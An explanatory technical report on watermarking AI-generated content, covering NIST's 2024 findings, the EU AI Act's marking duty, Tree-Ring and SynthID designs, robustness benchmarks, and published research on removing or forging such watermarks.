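# Making watermarks on AI-generated content robust to removal, forgery and transformation

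## What must a watermark withstand, and what did NIST leave unsolved?

A digital watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself, such as in the pixels of an image, the samples of a recording or the word choices of a text. Software can detect it, but people normally do not notice it. Papermakers fixed thin wire patterns to their moulds from the early thirteenth century to show which mill a sheet came from, and banknote printers later used watermarks against counterfeiters, as Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) recount in *SoK*, a survey of the field. Film and music companies adopted digital versions to fight piracy. Companies that run generative AI now use watermarks so that people can later find out which system made an image or a text.

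Zhao and colleagues explain why other ways of identifying AI-generated content fall short. A classifier can look for patterns typical of AI output, but published error rates typically stay above one in a thousand, and the patterns fade as generators improve. OpenAI withdrew its text classifier because it was not accurate enough. A company could instead keep a copy of everything its model produces, but this takes a lot of storage, puts private conversations at risk, and cannot work for a model that people download and run themselves.

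*Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (NIST AI 100-4), a November 2024 overview from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes watermarks from metadata, the descriptive fields usually stored in the same file as the content. Metadata can hold far more than a watermark, including dates, tools and a full editing history, and software can sign it cryptographically so that a recipient can check who vouched for it. But metadata is separate from the content, and social media platforms often strip it when users share files. A watermark is embedded in the content itself, so it has no separate field to delete. It can also carry an identifier that points to a metadata record stored elsewhere.

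### Where the mark goes in, and who can read it

The simplest image watermark overwrites the last binary digit of certain pixels. Nobody can see the change, but compression or cropping can destroy it, and anyone who knows which pixels were changed can overwrite them again. Newer methods spread the signal through the whole image.

They do so either after the item is made, with a post-hoc watermark, or during its creation, with an in-generation watermark. Separate software adds the post-hoc kind and can work without any information about the generator. The in-generation kind can use the way a diffusion model makes a picture. The model starts with a full-size image of random noise, and a neural network, guided by the user's prompt, removes a little of the noise at each step until a picture remains. The starting noise shapes the result, so whoever runs the model can hide a pattern in that noise,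 as a method called Tree-Ring does. Someone with access to the same model can later run the process backwards to estimate the starting noise and look for the pattern.

In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), the Google DeepMind team that built the company's SynthID watermark, compare post-hoc and in-generation marks. They chose a post-hoc design mainly because Google runs many generators and keeps replacing them, and one post-hoc detector can serve them all. However, a post-hoc mark always alters the finished image slightly. Some in-generation marks provably don't reduce quality, but they can make a model's outputs less varied. Detection can also be slow if it requires running a diffusion model backwards, which matters because the team expects detectors to run several orders of magnitude more often than the software that adds the marks.

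NIST calls a watermark public if everything needed to detect it is openly available, and private if only a chosen group can detect it. Public watermarks scale well because any platform can run the detector, but an attacker can also use it to test altered copies until one goes undetected, or study it to learn how to fake the mark. Private watermarks avoid much of this risk, but everyone else has to trust the company that holds the key, and a user may have to query a different service for every AI developer.

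### Robust and secure

NIST calls a watermark robust if it stays detectable after typical benign changes, such as compression, filtering or cropping for media and minor paraphrases or deletions for text. It calls a watermark secure if it resists people who try to remove it, tamper with it or insert a forged one.

Gowal and colleagues express the difference between robustness and security mathematically. Let f be the program that adds the mark to an image x, g the detector, τ an edit, and d(x, f(x)) the visible difference that the mark makes. For robustness, engineers choose f and g so that g(τ(f(x))) is right as often as possible on average over randomly drawn everyday edits τ, while keeping d(x, f(x)) below some small limit ε. For security, they must optimize for the worst edit an attacker can find instead of the average. Engineers know how to approach robustness as a training problem, but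 the team writes that security remains largely unsolved. For SynthID, they settled for making attacks difficult for people with limited information and computing power.

The limit ε also creates the main trade-off. NIST describes a watermark as a message sent down a noisy channel of limited capacity. Repeating the message in many parts of the image makes it harder to erase, but uses up room that could have held more payload, meaning information beyond the presence of the mark. Changing the image more strongly creates more room, but the changes eventually become visible. A designer can therefore make a mark more robust by reducing its payload or accepting visible distortion. Robustness doesn't always require this trade-off, since a mark placed in a representation of the image that rotation leaves unchanged survives rotation without repetition. Some images also have very little room for a mark.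 Gowal and colleagues had trouble with logos, sparse drawings and black-and-white photographs, and suggest leaving some nearly uniform images unmarked.

### A worked example

A detector can miss watermarked items or wrongly flag unmarked ones. Its true positive rate is the share of watermarked items it recognises, and its false positive rate is the share of unmarked items it flags. Neither rate is very informative alone, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect true positive rate.

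Suppose a detector reads 100 bits from an image, compares them with a known pattern, and flags the image as watermarked if at least 70 match. If the bits read from unmarked images behave like coin flips, about 50 will match by chance, and about 0.004% of unmarked images will be flagged. If compression flips a fifth of the bits in marked images, about 80 still match, and over 99% of these images are flagged. An attacker only needs to push the number of matches below 70, so part of the pattern can survive. If an attack leaves 53% of the bits correct, only about 0.04% of marked images are flagged.

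Raising the threshold to 75 would cut the false positive rate to about three in ten million, but the detector would then miss about 9% of the compressed images. The pattern in the example is fixed in advance and carries no message. Making it carry one would also increase false positives. If a company gave each of 1,000 customers a different, unrelated pattern and accepted a match with any of them, every unmarked image would get 1,000 chances to match by luck, and the false positive rate at the original threshold would climb to about 4%.

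This arithmetic assumes that the bits behave like coin flips, but Gowal and colleagues warn that real bits usually do not. The error can be large. If unmarked images matched 55% of the bits on average instead of 50%, about 0.15% of them would reach 70 matches, roughly forty times as many as the formula predicts.

The team therefore sets its thresholds on real data. They run the detector on a held-out collection of unmarked images. For each new image, they calculate what share of that collection scores at least as high, counting the new image itself. If they flag only images for which that share is at most 0.1%, for example, the false positive rate stays at or below 0.1%, however the bits are distributed. This works only while new images resemble the collection, and low rates need large collections. A rate of 0.004% needs at least about 25,000 images. A second collection, of watermarked images,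 lets the detector return no verdict on unclear cases. When reading published results on any watermark, it helps to check whether the false positive rate was calculated from a formula or measured on real images.

### What NIST concluded in November 2024

NIST found that researchers could consistently remove most current watermarks. Its figures come from separate studies with different detectors and attackers, so they show what is possible but can't be used to rank the media.

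For images, attackers can train an AI system on examples of marked images to strip a given watermark, without knowing how the watermark works. They can also add noise to an image and have a model remove it, which provably defeats any watermark that keeps the marked image's pixels close to those of the unmarked original. That proof doesn't cover watermarks added during generation, such as Tree-Ring, which may be more secure, but researchers have removed those when they had enough access to the detector or a large set of marked images. Forgery also worked against a wide variety of image watermarks and reduced detector performance by around 5 to 20%, depending on the method.

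Text is harder to watermark because it has less room for a signal, small changes are easy to notice, and some passages, such as the answer to "1 + 1 =", have only one sensible wording. Where the wording can vary, another model can remove the watermark by paraphrasing. Repeated paraphrasing cut detection to as little as 20% for texts of about 225 words, though it also somewhat lowered their quality. In practical settings, paraphrasing only slightly reduced detection in texts longer than about 400 words, but an attacker who has learned which words the watermark favours can remove it from longer texts too. Researchers have also forged watermarks, using their own unwatermarked model to produce text that detectors attributed to another model's watermark 80% of the time. Robustness also creates a weakness, because someone can insert a few offensive words into genuine output and the result still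 counts as watermarked.

NIST had much less to report on audio and video. Early work suggested that audio watermarks survive the distortions their designers trained them on, survive others much less well, and are not secure against deliberate attack. They resisted several kinds of forgery, but less so when the attacker had the watermarking model.

In every medium, watermarking is usually a separate step in the software that runs a generator, so anyone with the source code can remove that step. NIST also left open whether the effort and computing power that most removal attacks need would deter malicious people in practice. This affects how to read the rest of this report, because nearly all the evidence comes from researchers rather than from the people watermarks are supposed to stop.

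### The seven gaps

NIST closed its discussion of watermarks with seven "opportunities for further development":

1. More theory about which kinds of watermark can be secure, and under what circumstances, together with experiments on whether the assumptions behind the proofs hold in practice. The impossibility results for text, for example, assume things about the attacker's computing power and ability to edit without spoiling the text.
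2. Measurements of the accuracy, robustness and security of audio and video watermarks. Researchers should find out how far the results for images carry over, and adapt the techniques where they do not.
3. Studies of what users actually do: when and how often people, honest or malicious, try to remove or fake watermarks, and how often they succeed.
4. New techniques, which could come from new features of the content to alter, new ways of altering them, or new combinations of features, methods and media.
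5. Ways to change a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so that its output carries a watermark with no extra software. Deleting a line of code would then no longer be enough, although NIST notes that a little further training may undo such a change.
6. Watermarks that scale like public ones and are as secure as private ones, so that anyone could check for the mark without learning how to remove or forge it.
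7. More capacity for text watermarks and other marks applied during generation. Most text watermarks convey only their own presence, and NIST would like them to carry a model identifier or other metadata.

These gaps require very different kinds of work. The third needs only data, not new mathematics, and platforms and AI companies probably hold much of that data. The sixth may be the hardest, because whatever makes a detector useful to everyone also helps attackers.

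### Who has taken up the problem since

On 14 July 2025 Australia and Canada published the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content*, a non-binding document. France, the European Commission, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom also support it; the United States is not listed. The agenda responds most directly to NIST by calling for better benchmarks of removal, tampering and forgery across images, audio, video and text. It also notes a problem missing from NIST's seven points, which is that existing text watermarks do not survive translation into another language, something an ordinary reader may do with no bad intent. The agenda acknowledges that experts disagree about how much these problems matter. Some researchers stress that attackers can beat even the strongest watermarks, while others consider watermarks reliable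 enough against less sophisticated adversaries to reduce harm at scale.

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect the output as artificial. The solutions must be effective, interoperable, and "robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", according to the text reproduced in *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. The European Commission's Q&A page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, says the requirement also takes into account the limits of each type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and that source code and very short strings are exempt.

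The Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content, and a watermark is one way to do so. Zhao and colleagues point out that the Act's explanatory recitals mention watermarks and cryptographic methods as possible techniques. A voluntary code of practice gives providers a recognised way to comply, and the law firm Faegre Drinker, in *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate*, reads it as generally requiring several layers of marking. The article's four adjectives do not include "secure", so it is open to argument whether a mark that survives compression but not a determined attacker is legally "robust". The feasibility clause also lets a provider reply that nobody can yet do better, though that reply gets weaker whenever someone solves one of the problems NIST left unsolved.

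Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty. National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

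## How can a watermark survive cropping, compression and re-encoding?

Ordinary editing can weaken a watermark or move it. Compression and blurring weaken it by removing faint, fine detail. People hardly notice this detail, which is why compression discards it and also why it is the easiest place to hide a mark. Cropping, rotating and resizing can leave the signal strong but move it, so the detector looks for each piece in the wrong place.

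In *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*, Bistroń and Piotrowski (2026) wrote 64 bits onto a grid of squares covering an image, then applied two edits that changed the pixel values by almost exactly the same amount. Halving the brightness left 0.01% of the bits wrong, but cropping to half the area and enlarging the remainder left 49% wrong, about what guessing would give.

A watermark can survive when an image is moved if its pattern looks the same afterwards, as in Tree-Ring. Developers can also train the watermarking software on edited images until it works on them, as Google did with SynthID.

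### Tree-Ring

Tree-Ring, which Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023, hides its pattern in the frequencies of a diffusion model's starting noise. A calculation called the Fourier transform rewrites any grid of numbers as a sum of waves and gives the size and position of each wave. On a map of the results, broad waves appear near the centre and fine ones farther out.

Marking an image takes three steps:

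1. The software draws ordinary random noise z and computes its Fourier transform, F(z).
2. It selects a disc M around the centre of the map and overwrites the values there with a secret key k. All points at the same distance from the centre get the same value, so the key forms rings. The values come from the range that ordinary noise would have.
3. It turns the map back into noise, and the diffusion model generates a picture from that noise as usual.

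To check an image, the detector runs generation backwards and obtains an estimate ẑ of the starting noise. It then computes the average gap between the recovered values and the key:

D = (1/|M|) Σ |F(ẑ)ᵢ − kᵢ|, summed over all points i in M

The detector flags the image if D is below a threshold. It also recovers noise from an unmarked image, but that noise is unrelated to the key, so D is large. The noise estimate is never exact, partly because the detector doesn't know the user's prompt, but averaging over many points makes small errors tolerable.

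The rings help the watermark survive rotation because rotating a picture rotates its frequency map by the same angle, and a ring rotated about its centre is unchanged. Cropping also does limited damage because each value on the map depends on the whole noise grid, so losing part of the picture changes all the values a little instead of deleting some of them.

Rings help a watermark survive rotation but don't guarantee that it will, because this reasoning covers the pattern and not the backward run. Bistroń and Piotrowski recount that ZoDiac's developers, who built a later diffusion-based watermark, found that all but one of the methods they evaluated failed under rotation. The developers attributed the failures to the backward run, which doesn't turn a rotated picture into noise rotated by the same amount.

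Detection is also slow because the backward run takes many passes through the diffusion model or a similar one. Tree-Ring's pattern can carry little data because it is symmetric.

Gaussian Shading (2024) added a message by using encrypted bits to choose which part of the normal distribution each noise value comes from, which makes a single marked image statistically indistinguishable from an unmarked one. Pseudorandom codes, which Gunn, Zhao and Song applied to images in 2025, use a fresh random-looking pattern for every image, so nobody without the key can learn anything from even a large collection. They also include error correction, so the detector can still read a damaged mark. But adding a message brings back the problem of movement. Bistroń and Piotrowski note that watermarks that tie message bits to positions in the noise reportedly fail when rotation shifts those positions.

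### SynthID-Image

SynthID-Image has no hand-designed pattern. Two neural networks learn together: an encoder f, which adds the mark, and a decoder g, which looks for it. During training the encoder marks an image x, the software applies a random edit τ, and the decoder has to say whether a mark is present. The decoder also sees edited images without a mark. Gowal and colleagues write the objective as:

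minimise over f and g: E[ ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1) ], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here E is the average over images and edits, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, with +1 for "marked" and −1 for "unmarked". The first term penalises missed marks and the second penalises false alarms. The final condition keeps the visible change d below the limit ε. The encoder therefore learns to put the signal where common edits do it little damage, and the decoder learns what the signal looks like after those edits. A separate objective trains the decoder to recover the payload bits.

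The post-hoc design lets one detector serve all Google's generators, and the payload can record which generator made an image. The design also proved easier to debug, update and switch off, and Google can offer it to other companies without exposing a generator. Testing is easier too, because testers can compare the same picture with and without the mark. During development, team members tried to pick out the marked picture from such pairs, and the target was a success rate within ten percentage points of chance.

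### Google's transformation tests

In October 2025 the team published tests of SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partners. It hides a 136-bit payload in a 512-by-512-pixel image. The tests compared it with StegaStamp, Adobe's TrustMark, Microsoft's InvisMark, and two systems from Meta, Watermark Anything (WAM) and Video Seal. All five add the watermark after the image is generated, so the tests don't show how SynthID compares with Tree-Ring.

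Each system marked 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection. The team then applied 30 "basic" transformations, including rotations, flips, brightness changes, photo filters and overlaid text, each at random strengths and again at its strongest setting. The table gives true positive rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%, with figures for the rival systems rounded.

| System | Payload (bits) | All edits, random strength | All edits, strongest | Combined edits, strongest | Spatial edits, strongest |
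|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 136 | 99.98% | 99.72% | 98.06% | 99.97% |
| WAM | 32 | 91% | 83% | 56% | 76% |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 256 | 89% | 77% | 31% | 52% |
| TrustMark (better of two variants) | 100 | 79% | 69% | 21% | 26% |
| StegaStamp | 100 | 72% | 67% | 27% | 16% |
| InvisMark | 100 | 70% | 60% | 7% | 50% |

Without edits, every system recognised at least 99.9% of its marked images, so the edits caused these gaps. Testing only one kind of edit can be misleading. StegaStamp recognised every image after the strongest noise, overlays and quality loss, but only about 16% after the strongest spatial edits. It also left the most visible traces of any system.

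SynthID-O did worst on combined edits at full strength, missing about one image in fifty. The published figures are averages within categories, so detection may be worse for an individual edit. Google's tools had created more than 100 billion images and videos by spring 2026, according to Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026), so even a 0.02% miss rate would leave more than 20 million of them undetected.

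Reading the payload is harder than detecting the mark. After the strongest combined edits, SynthID-O recovered 89% of the payload's 136 bits, leaving about 14 wrong before any error correction. Using the payload bits for detection, instead of the separate detection score, lowered the true positive rate for those edits from 98% to about 92%.

Gowal and colleagues argue that earlier tests made watermarks look more robust than they were. Gaussian Shading's tests left out rotations and flips, while those of Stable Signature, an in-generation watermark, and WAVES, a widely used benchmark, left out several kinds of noise. Many researchers tried each edit at only one strength, usually a high one, although a neural network may handle a quarter turn better than a slight tilt. Some also set a different detection threshold for each group of edits, which is impossible in practice because the person checking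 an image doesn't know how it has been edited.

Google's test isn't neutral either. The company chose the edits and tested its own system, which it had built around a catalogue of edits it considered relevant. The rivals' developers had trained for other lists. As a useful check, Bistroń and Piotrowski propose that researchers label every test edit as absent from training, present at the same strength, or present only at other strengths. Without those labels, a reader can't tell how well SynthID-O would handle an edit it wasn't trained on.

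Still, SynthID-O's lead is probably too large to come from the choice of edits alone. The lead also held at other image sizes. With photographs at their original resolution, SynthID-O was 17 percentage points ahead of the next best system at the strongest settings.

### The McConnell image

On 7 July 2026 an X account posted a picture that seemed to show the US senator Mitch McConnell on life support. *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, published by The Next Web, reported that the picture spread on X and Reddit and that its watermark survived repeated screenshots. A screenshot redraws the picture at the size shown on the screen, may add borders, and drops any metadata in the original file. The next platform often compresses the result again. The fact-checking site Snopes still found the SynthID mark. Payne (2026), in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On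 Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, reported that the mark pointed to OpenAI's tools, not Google's.

The case shows that a watermark can survive ordinary sharing, but not how often it does. A detector can't distinguish a fake that has lost its watermark from any other unmarked picture, so a case like this can only come from a fake whose watermark survived.

For the same reason, a negative result is only weak evidence that an image is real. When McConnell's office released a photograph of the senator, PolitiFact ran it through Google's and OpenAI's checkers, and neither found a signal. The journalists also consulted forensic experts, who found no evidence of AI generation. They needed that second opinion because Google's public checker covers only images made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao (Novak, 2026, *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*).

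Snopes now uses SynthID in nearly all its stories about fake images, but advises against relying on it alone. The European Broadcasting Union's publication EBU Spotlight warns that the detector may work less well on very compressed or heavily edited material. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* tells users to crop a screenshot closely before checking it, so some of the robustness depends on the user.

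### Where training stops helping

Training on an edit can help a watermark survive it, but the encoder can learn from the edit only if the edit has a smooth mathematical form. This is because a neural network learns by tracing its errors back through every step that produced them, and the edit sits between the encoder and the decoder. Blur and brightness changes are smooth in this sense, but a real video codec, the software that compresses and decompresses video, is not, because it rounds numbers and makes many either-or choices.

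Developers can train the watermarking model with an imitation of the codec, though the imitation is never exact. Or they can freeze the watermark encoder and train only the decoder on images that have gone through the real codec.

Bistroń and Piotrowski tested decoder-only training on their 64-bit watermark, using a frozen encoder that had been trained without any edits. The table shows the percentage of bits that three versions of the decoder got wrong, where guessing would give 50%.

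| Edit | No training on edits | Trained on colour changes and blur | Trained on those plus H.264 video compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light H.264 compression | 10.9% | 13.2% | 20.3% |
| Mild blur | 1.64% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 40.5% | 7.5% | 48.0% |

Training on blur worked, and it also helped against speckled noise that the decoder had not been trained on. Training on video compression almost doubled the errors it was supposed to reduce and wiped out the gain against noise. Training on JPEG compression failed in the same way. Both probably failed because the encoder had put its signal where compression destroys it, leaving nothing for the decoder to read. The researchers suspect that trying to learn an impossible task also disrupted the rest of the training.

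Training also did little to help the decoder handle movement. Training on rotations of up to 10 degrees reduced the error rate on 5-degree rotations only from 2.1% to 1.8%. The size of the squares that held the bits mattered more. After a 10-degree rotation, the decoder misread 22% of the bits when the squares were 32 pixels wide and 50% when they were 2 pixels wide.

Smaller squares also meant a larger payload, so the researchers tried to separate their effects. They put four times as many bits on a grid of the same 8-pixel squares, and the error rate hardly changed. But that rate was already close to random guessing, which weakens this evidence.

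Strengthening the mark is not a general solution. Doubling the strength of the 64-bit mark raised the error rate on unedited images from 0.01% to 1.5%, partly because some pixels had reached pure black or white and could not change further. For the 16,384-bit mark, strengthening it by only 25% raised the error rate from 0.06% to 2.7%.

These results apply to watermarks that use a grid and a frozen encoder. SynthID trained its encoder and decoder together, as did Video Seal. Video Seal then trained the decoder alone, which made it better at reading watermarks in compressed video. Training only the decoder can evidently help once the encoder has been trained on realistic edits.

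The finding still matters for deployed systems because, as Gowal and colleagues explain, Google can update its decoder at any time but cannot change the marks in images already in circulation. If a new compression format destroys those marks, a better decoder won't recover them.

### Audio and video

Results for still images apply only partly to video, which offers more places to hide a mark. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that the video version of SynthID marks every frame. A short clip cut from a longer video therefore still contains marked frames, and a detector can combine readings from several of them.

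In Bistroń and Piotrowski's experiment, the untrained decoder misread about 30% of the bits in a still image at a common H.264 setting. By a rough calculation, if 25 frames carried the same bits and the errors were independent from frame to frame, taking the majority value for each bit would leave fewer than 2% of the bits wrong.

Video codecs build many frames from their neighbours and store mainly the differences, so the same damage can carry over from one frame to the next. Codecs also compress some scenes much more heavily than others, so an average result across videos can hide those in which the mark is lost. Bistroń and Piotrowski note that tests of image watermarks against real video codecs remain uncommon, and that most come from developers of video systems. Their own codec tests used still images, so they don't measure how well any watermark survives in video.

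Conventional audio compression removes detail that listeners are unlikely to notice, much as JPEG does for images. A neural codec instead turns the recording into a compact description and uses a neural network to synthesise the sound again. The new recording can sound almost the same while containing none of the original samples. Bistroń and Piotrowski say the equivalent process for images replaces the carrier rather than weakening the watermark signal, and warn that it is unclear whether training on ordinary distortions prepares a watermark for this.

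An audio watermark would therefore have to be part of what the codec's description preserves. SynthID-O's 99.98% result doesn't show whether this is possible, because that test involved only still images and no edit that rebuilt the content. As neural codecs spread, a recording could lose its watermark in an ordinary call or upload, without anyone trying to remove it.

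## Can a watermark be made that nobody can remove?

A neural codec can destroy a watermark by accident because it rebuilds a recording instead of copying it. A regeneration attack deliberately rebuilds an image to remove its watermark. In the basic version, diffusion purification, the attacker adds random noise to a marked image and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proved that enough noise defeats any mark that changes an image only slightly. A broader argument covers other marks but needs stronger assumptions. The best methods of 2026 survive many removal attacks, but not all.

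### Why noise erases a faint mark

A diffusion model can convincingly restore a lightly noised picture because it has learned what faces, skies and edges usually look like. It has not learned the watermark's faint secret pattern, so once noise obscures that pattern, the model replaces it with ordinary detail.

Zhao and colleagues' proof limits how well any detector can do afterwards, including detectors that nobody has invented yet. Let D be the furthest the mark moves an image, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to all its pixel values. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise added to each value, and a the detector's false positive rate. Then:

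true positive rate ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + D/s)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The proof has four steps:

1. With noise added, the unmarked and marked versions of an image become two bell-shaped clouds of possible images. The clouds have the same shape, and their centres are at most D apart.
2. Only the line between the centres helps to tell them apart. The detector's task is therefore no easier than guessing whether a single number came from a normal distribution centred on 0 or on D/s, each with a standard deviation of 1.
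3. The best test flags numbers above a threshold. Setting the threshold for a false positive rate of a gives the formula.
4. The denoiser sees only the noisy image, so it cannot put back information about the mark that the noise has hidden.

The proof in the paper's appendix has s² where the theorem has s. This looks like a slip, since the second step requires dividing by s.

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, Φ⁻¹(a) is −3.09. If D/s = 1, the true positive rate can't exceed Φ(−2.09), or about 2%. The limit rises to about 46% at D/s = 3 and to 97% at D/s = 5, which hardly restricts the detector.

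The guarantee is weaker in practice than it sounds, because D adds up changes across the whole image while s applies to each value separately. A 512-by-512 colour image has 786,432 values. Changing each by one step on the usual 0-to-255 scale makes D about 887, and noise of that size would destroy the picture. But the bound covers even an ideal detector that has both the original and the marked image. Real detectors have neither, so they can fail with far less noise. Attackers can also add the noise to a compressed representation of the image that has already lost part of the mark. The formula then uses L × D, where L measures how much of the mark the compression keeps.

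A second theorem shows that a denoiser that can restore a noisy unmarked image will restore the marked version almost as reliably. Whether the restored image is usable therefore depends on how much noise the denoiser can handle, which only experiments can show. Zhao and colleagues tested four post-hoc watermarks on 500 photographs and 500 generated images. For three of the watermarks, regeneration removed at least 98% of the marks and generally kept image quality high. Removing the fourth, StegaStamp, required much more noise, which reduced image quality somewhat. StegaStamp also alters images the most, so its resistance fits the theory.

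### Marks that change the picture

The bound is of little use against Tree-Ring, which hides its pattern in the starting noise and so changes the image's composition. Given the same prompt, a model might produce an astronaut on a horse both with and without the mark, but the two pictures would look different. The distance D between them is then so large that noise on the same scale would destroy the scene along with the mark. Users don't mind the difference because they never see the unmarked version.

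In Zhao and colleagues' tests, detectors still recognised at least 99.4% of Tree-Ring images after regeneration, at a 1% false positive rate. But another team soon showed that Tree-Ring isn't secure, even though the proof doesn't cover it.

Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, derived a similar bound for the sum of a detector's two error rates and also found that diffusion purification failed against Tree-Ring. Without access to the real detector, they then trained a substitute classifier on marked and unmarked images and made small pixel changes that fooled the substitute. The same changes fooled the real detector. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random marked image above a random unmarked one, fell to 0.14. Guessing would give 0.5, so the detector usually ranked marked images below unmarked ones.

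Even so, Saberi and colleagues called a robust watermark difficult but "not necessarily impossible". In TRAILS's *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them*, Tom Goldstein, one of Tree-Ring's creators, accepted that sophisticated attackers will always evade watermarks but defended them as a way to catch less capable attackers. Soheil Feizi, who worked on the attack, doubted that watermarking was a good use of companies' resources.

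### The broader impossibility argument

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, did not assume that the mark is faint. They asked whether any watermark can be "strong", meaning that an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without significantly lowering the quality of the output. They proved that none can if two assumptions hold:

- **The attacker can judge quality.** For a prompt x and an output y, the attacker can compute a score Q(x, y) between 0 and 1.
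- **The attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality.** A feasible number of these changes must also be enough to wander through the whole range of good outputs.

The attacker starts with a marked output, makes a small change, keeps the change if the score is no lower than the original's, and repeats. After enough rounds, the result no longer depends on the marked output, which was its only link to the secret key. By definition, a detector with a 0.1% false positive rate flags an output unrelated to its key at most 0.1% of the time, so the attacker escapes about 99.9% of the time. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or the watermarking method, and can use weaker models than the one under attack.

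Zhang and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that checking an answer is usually no harder than producing it. They concede that the second is subtler. It fails when a prompt has only one good answer, such as a request to solve a set of equations in a fixed format, but that answer can't be watermarked either, because the model has no choices in which to hide the mark. They also expect better models to favour the attacker. For example, someone could ask for an essay that meets an arbitrary extra condition so narrow that only one good essay satisfies it. A model able to write that essay could not watermark it.

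The argument seems weakest when the attacker wants one particular output. A student may accept any essay that earns the same grade, but someone spreading a fake photograph of a politician needs that politician in that scene. A stricter quality score leaves fewer acceptable images, and the attacker may be unable to reach all of them through small changes. The proof also assumes that repeated small changes take the attacker through the range of good outputs quickly enough.

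Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) ran a version of the attack on images in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*. Their version removed the watermark from all 123 images tested, but in a separate sample, only 47 of 100 outputs stayed within the study's limit on visible change.

### Newer watermarks

*SERUM* (Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2026) describes an in-generation watermark that mixes one fixed, secret noise pattern into the starting noise of every image. A small neural network learns to recognise the pattern's effects in finished images, so detection doesn't require running the diffusion model backwards. The team compared SERUM with RingID, an extension of Tree-Ring; GaussMarker, which combines Tree-Ring with Gaussian Shading; and Stable Signature, which alters the part of the model that turns its internal representation into pixels. The table gives true positive rates at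 a 1% false positive rate.

| Attack | SERUM | RingID | GaussMarker | Stable Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding by a neural compression model | 99.9% | 100.0% | 98.4% | 2.7% |
| Light regeneration | 99.7% | 98.2% | 89.3% | 1.3% |
| Light regeneration, repeated | 99.4% | 84.1% | 65.8% | 0.6% |
| Guided regeneration | 99.6% | 77.8% | 91.1% | 0.9% |
| Heavy regeneration | 88.5% | 32.6% | 9.7% | 0.4% |
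| Heavy regeneration, repeated | 90.8% | 24.9% | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| Turning the image into video | 58.2% | 40.2% | 41.4% | 1.6% |

Stable Signature performed about the same as a detector that flags 1% of images at random. It adds its watermark during generation, but it changes only fine pixel detail, not the composition, so it shares the weakness of faint post-hoc marks. Tree-Ring withstood regeneration in 2023, but its successor, RingID, did not withstand heavier attacks.

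SERUM's detector was not trained on any of these attacks, which makes its results more impressive. But its developers ran the tests themselves, on Stable Diffusion models, and allowed ten times as many false positives as Google did in its SynthID tests. A stricter threshold would lower the detection rates by an unknown amount.

*WaveMark* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) hides a 64-bit message in the starting noise. It stores 31 copies of each bit at different positions and scales, so that a single kind of damage is less likely to destroy them all. Its detector accepts an image if at least 46 of the 64 bits (71.9%) match. The team calculated the false positive rate, about 0.03%, from the coin-flip formula and did not measure it on real images.

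They tried 14 attacks on 100 images each and reported the average share of bits recovered:

- **Five ordinary edits**, such as cropping and JPEG compression: 98.8% to 100%.
- **Four regeneration attacks**: 98.3%, 96.7%, 79.5% and 54.2%.
- **Five attacks that optimise changes to the image or its internal representation**: 84.7% to 98.7%.

Some images can fall below the threshold even when the average is above it. At an average of 79.5%, about 5% of images would have fewer than 46 matching bits if bit errors were independent and equally common in all images. The share would probably be higher in practice, since some images have more errors than others.

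WaveMark recovered about 88% of bits under each of the two newest attacks, while the best rival methods recovered 61% and 75%. Cao and colleagues had developed both attacks themselves, so they knew what the watermark had to resist. Other methods did better on some other tests. For example, Gaussian Shading kept 93% of its bits under the regeneration attack that cut WaveMark to 79.5%. All seven methods fell to 54% or less on at least one of the 14 tests, which is close to or below what guessing would give.

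WaveMark's worst result, 54.2%, came from an attack that treats the image as the first frame of a video and predicts the next one. SERUM also did worst against an attack of this kind. Cao and colleagues note that the predicted frame differs substantially from the original image, so it may not be usable by an attacker who needs that exact picture.

### What removal leaves behind

Someone who removes a watermark usually wants the image to pass as ordinary, but fooling the watermark detector may not be enough. Goonatilake and Ateniese trained a separate forensic detector to recognise the output of each of six removal methods. With thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate, each detector caught at least 99% of the images its method had processed.

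They then took five of the methods and checked 150 marked images for each. An attack counted as successful only if the watermark was gone, the picture stayed close to the original, and the forensic detector missed the attack. One of the 750 images met all three conditions. In a separate test, regeneration of the kind Zhao and colleagues used removed the watermark from only 2 of 186 images. That watermark was embedded during generation using pseudorandom codes, a kind the 2023 proof doesn't cover.

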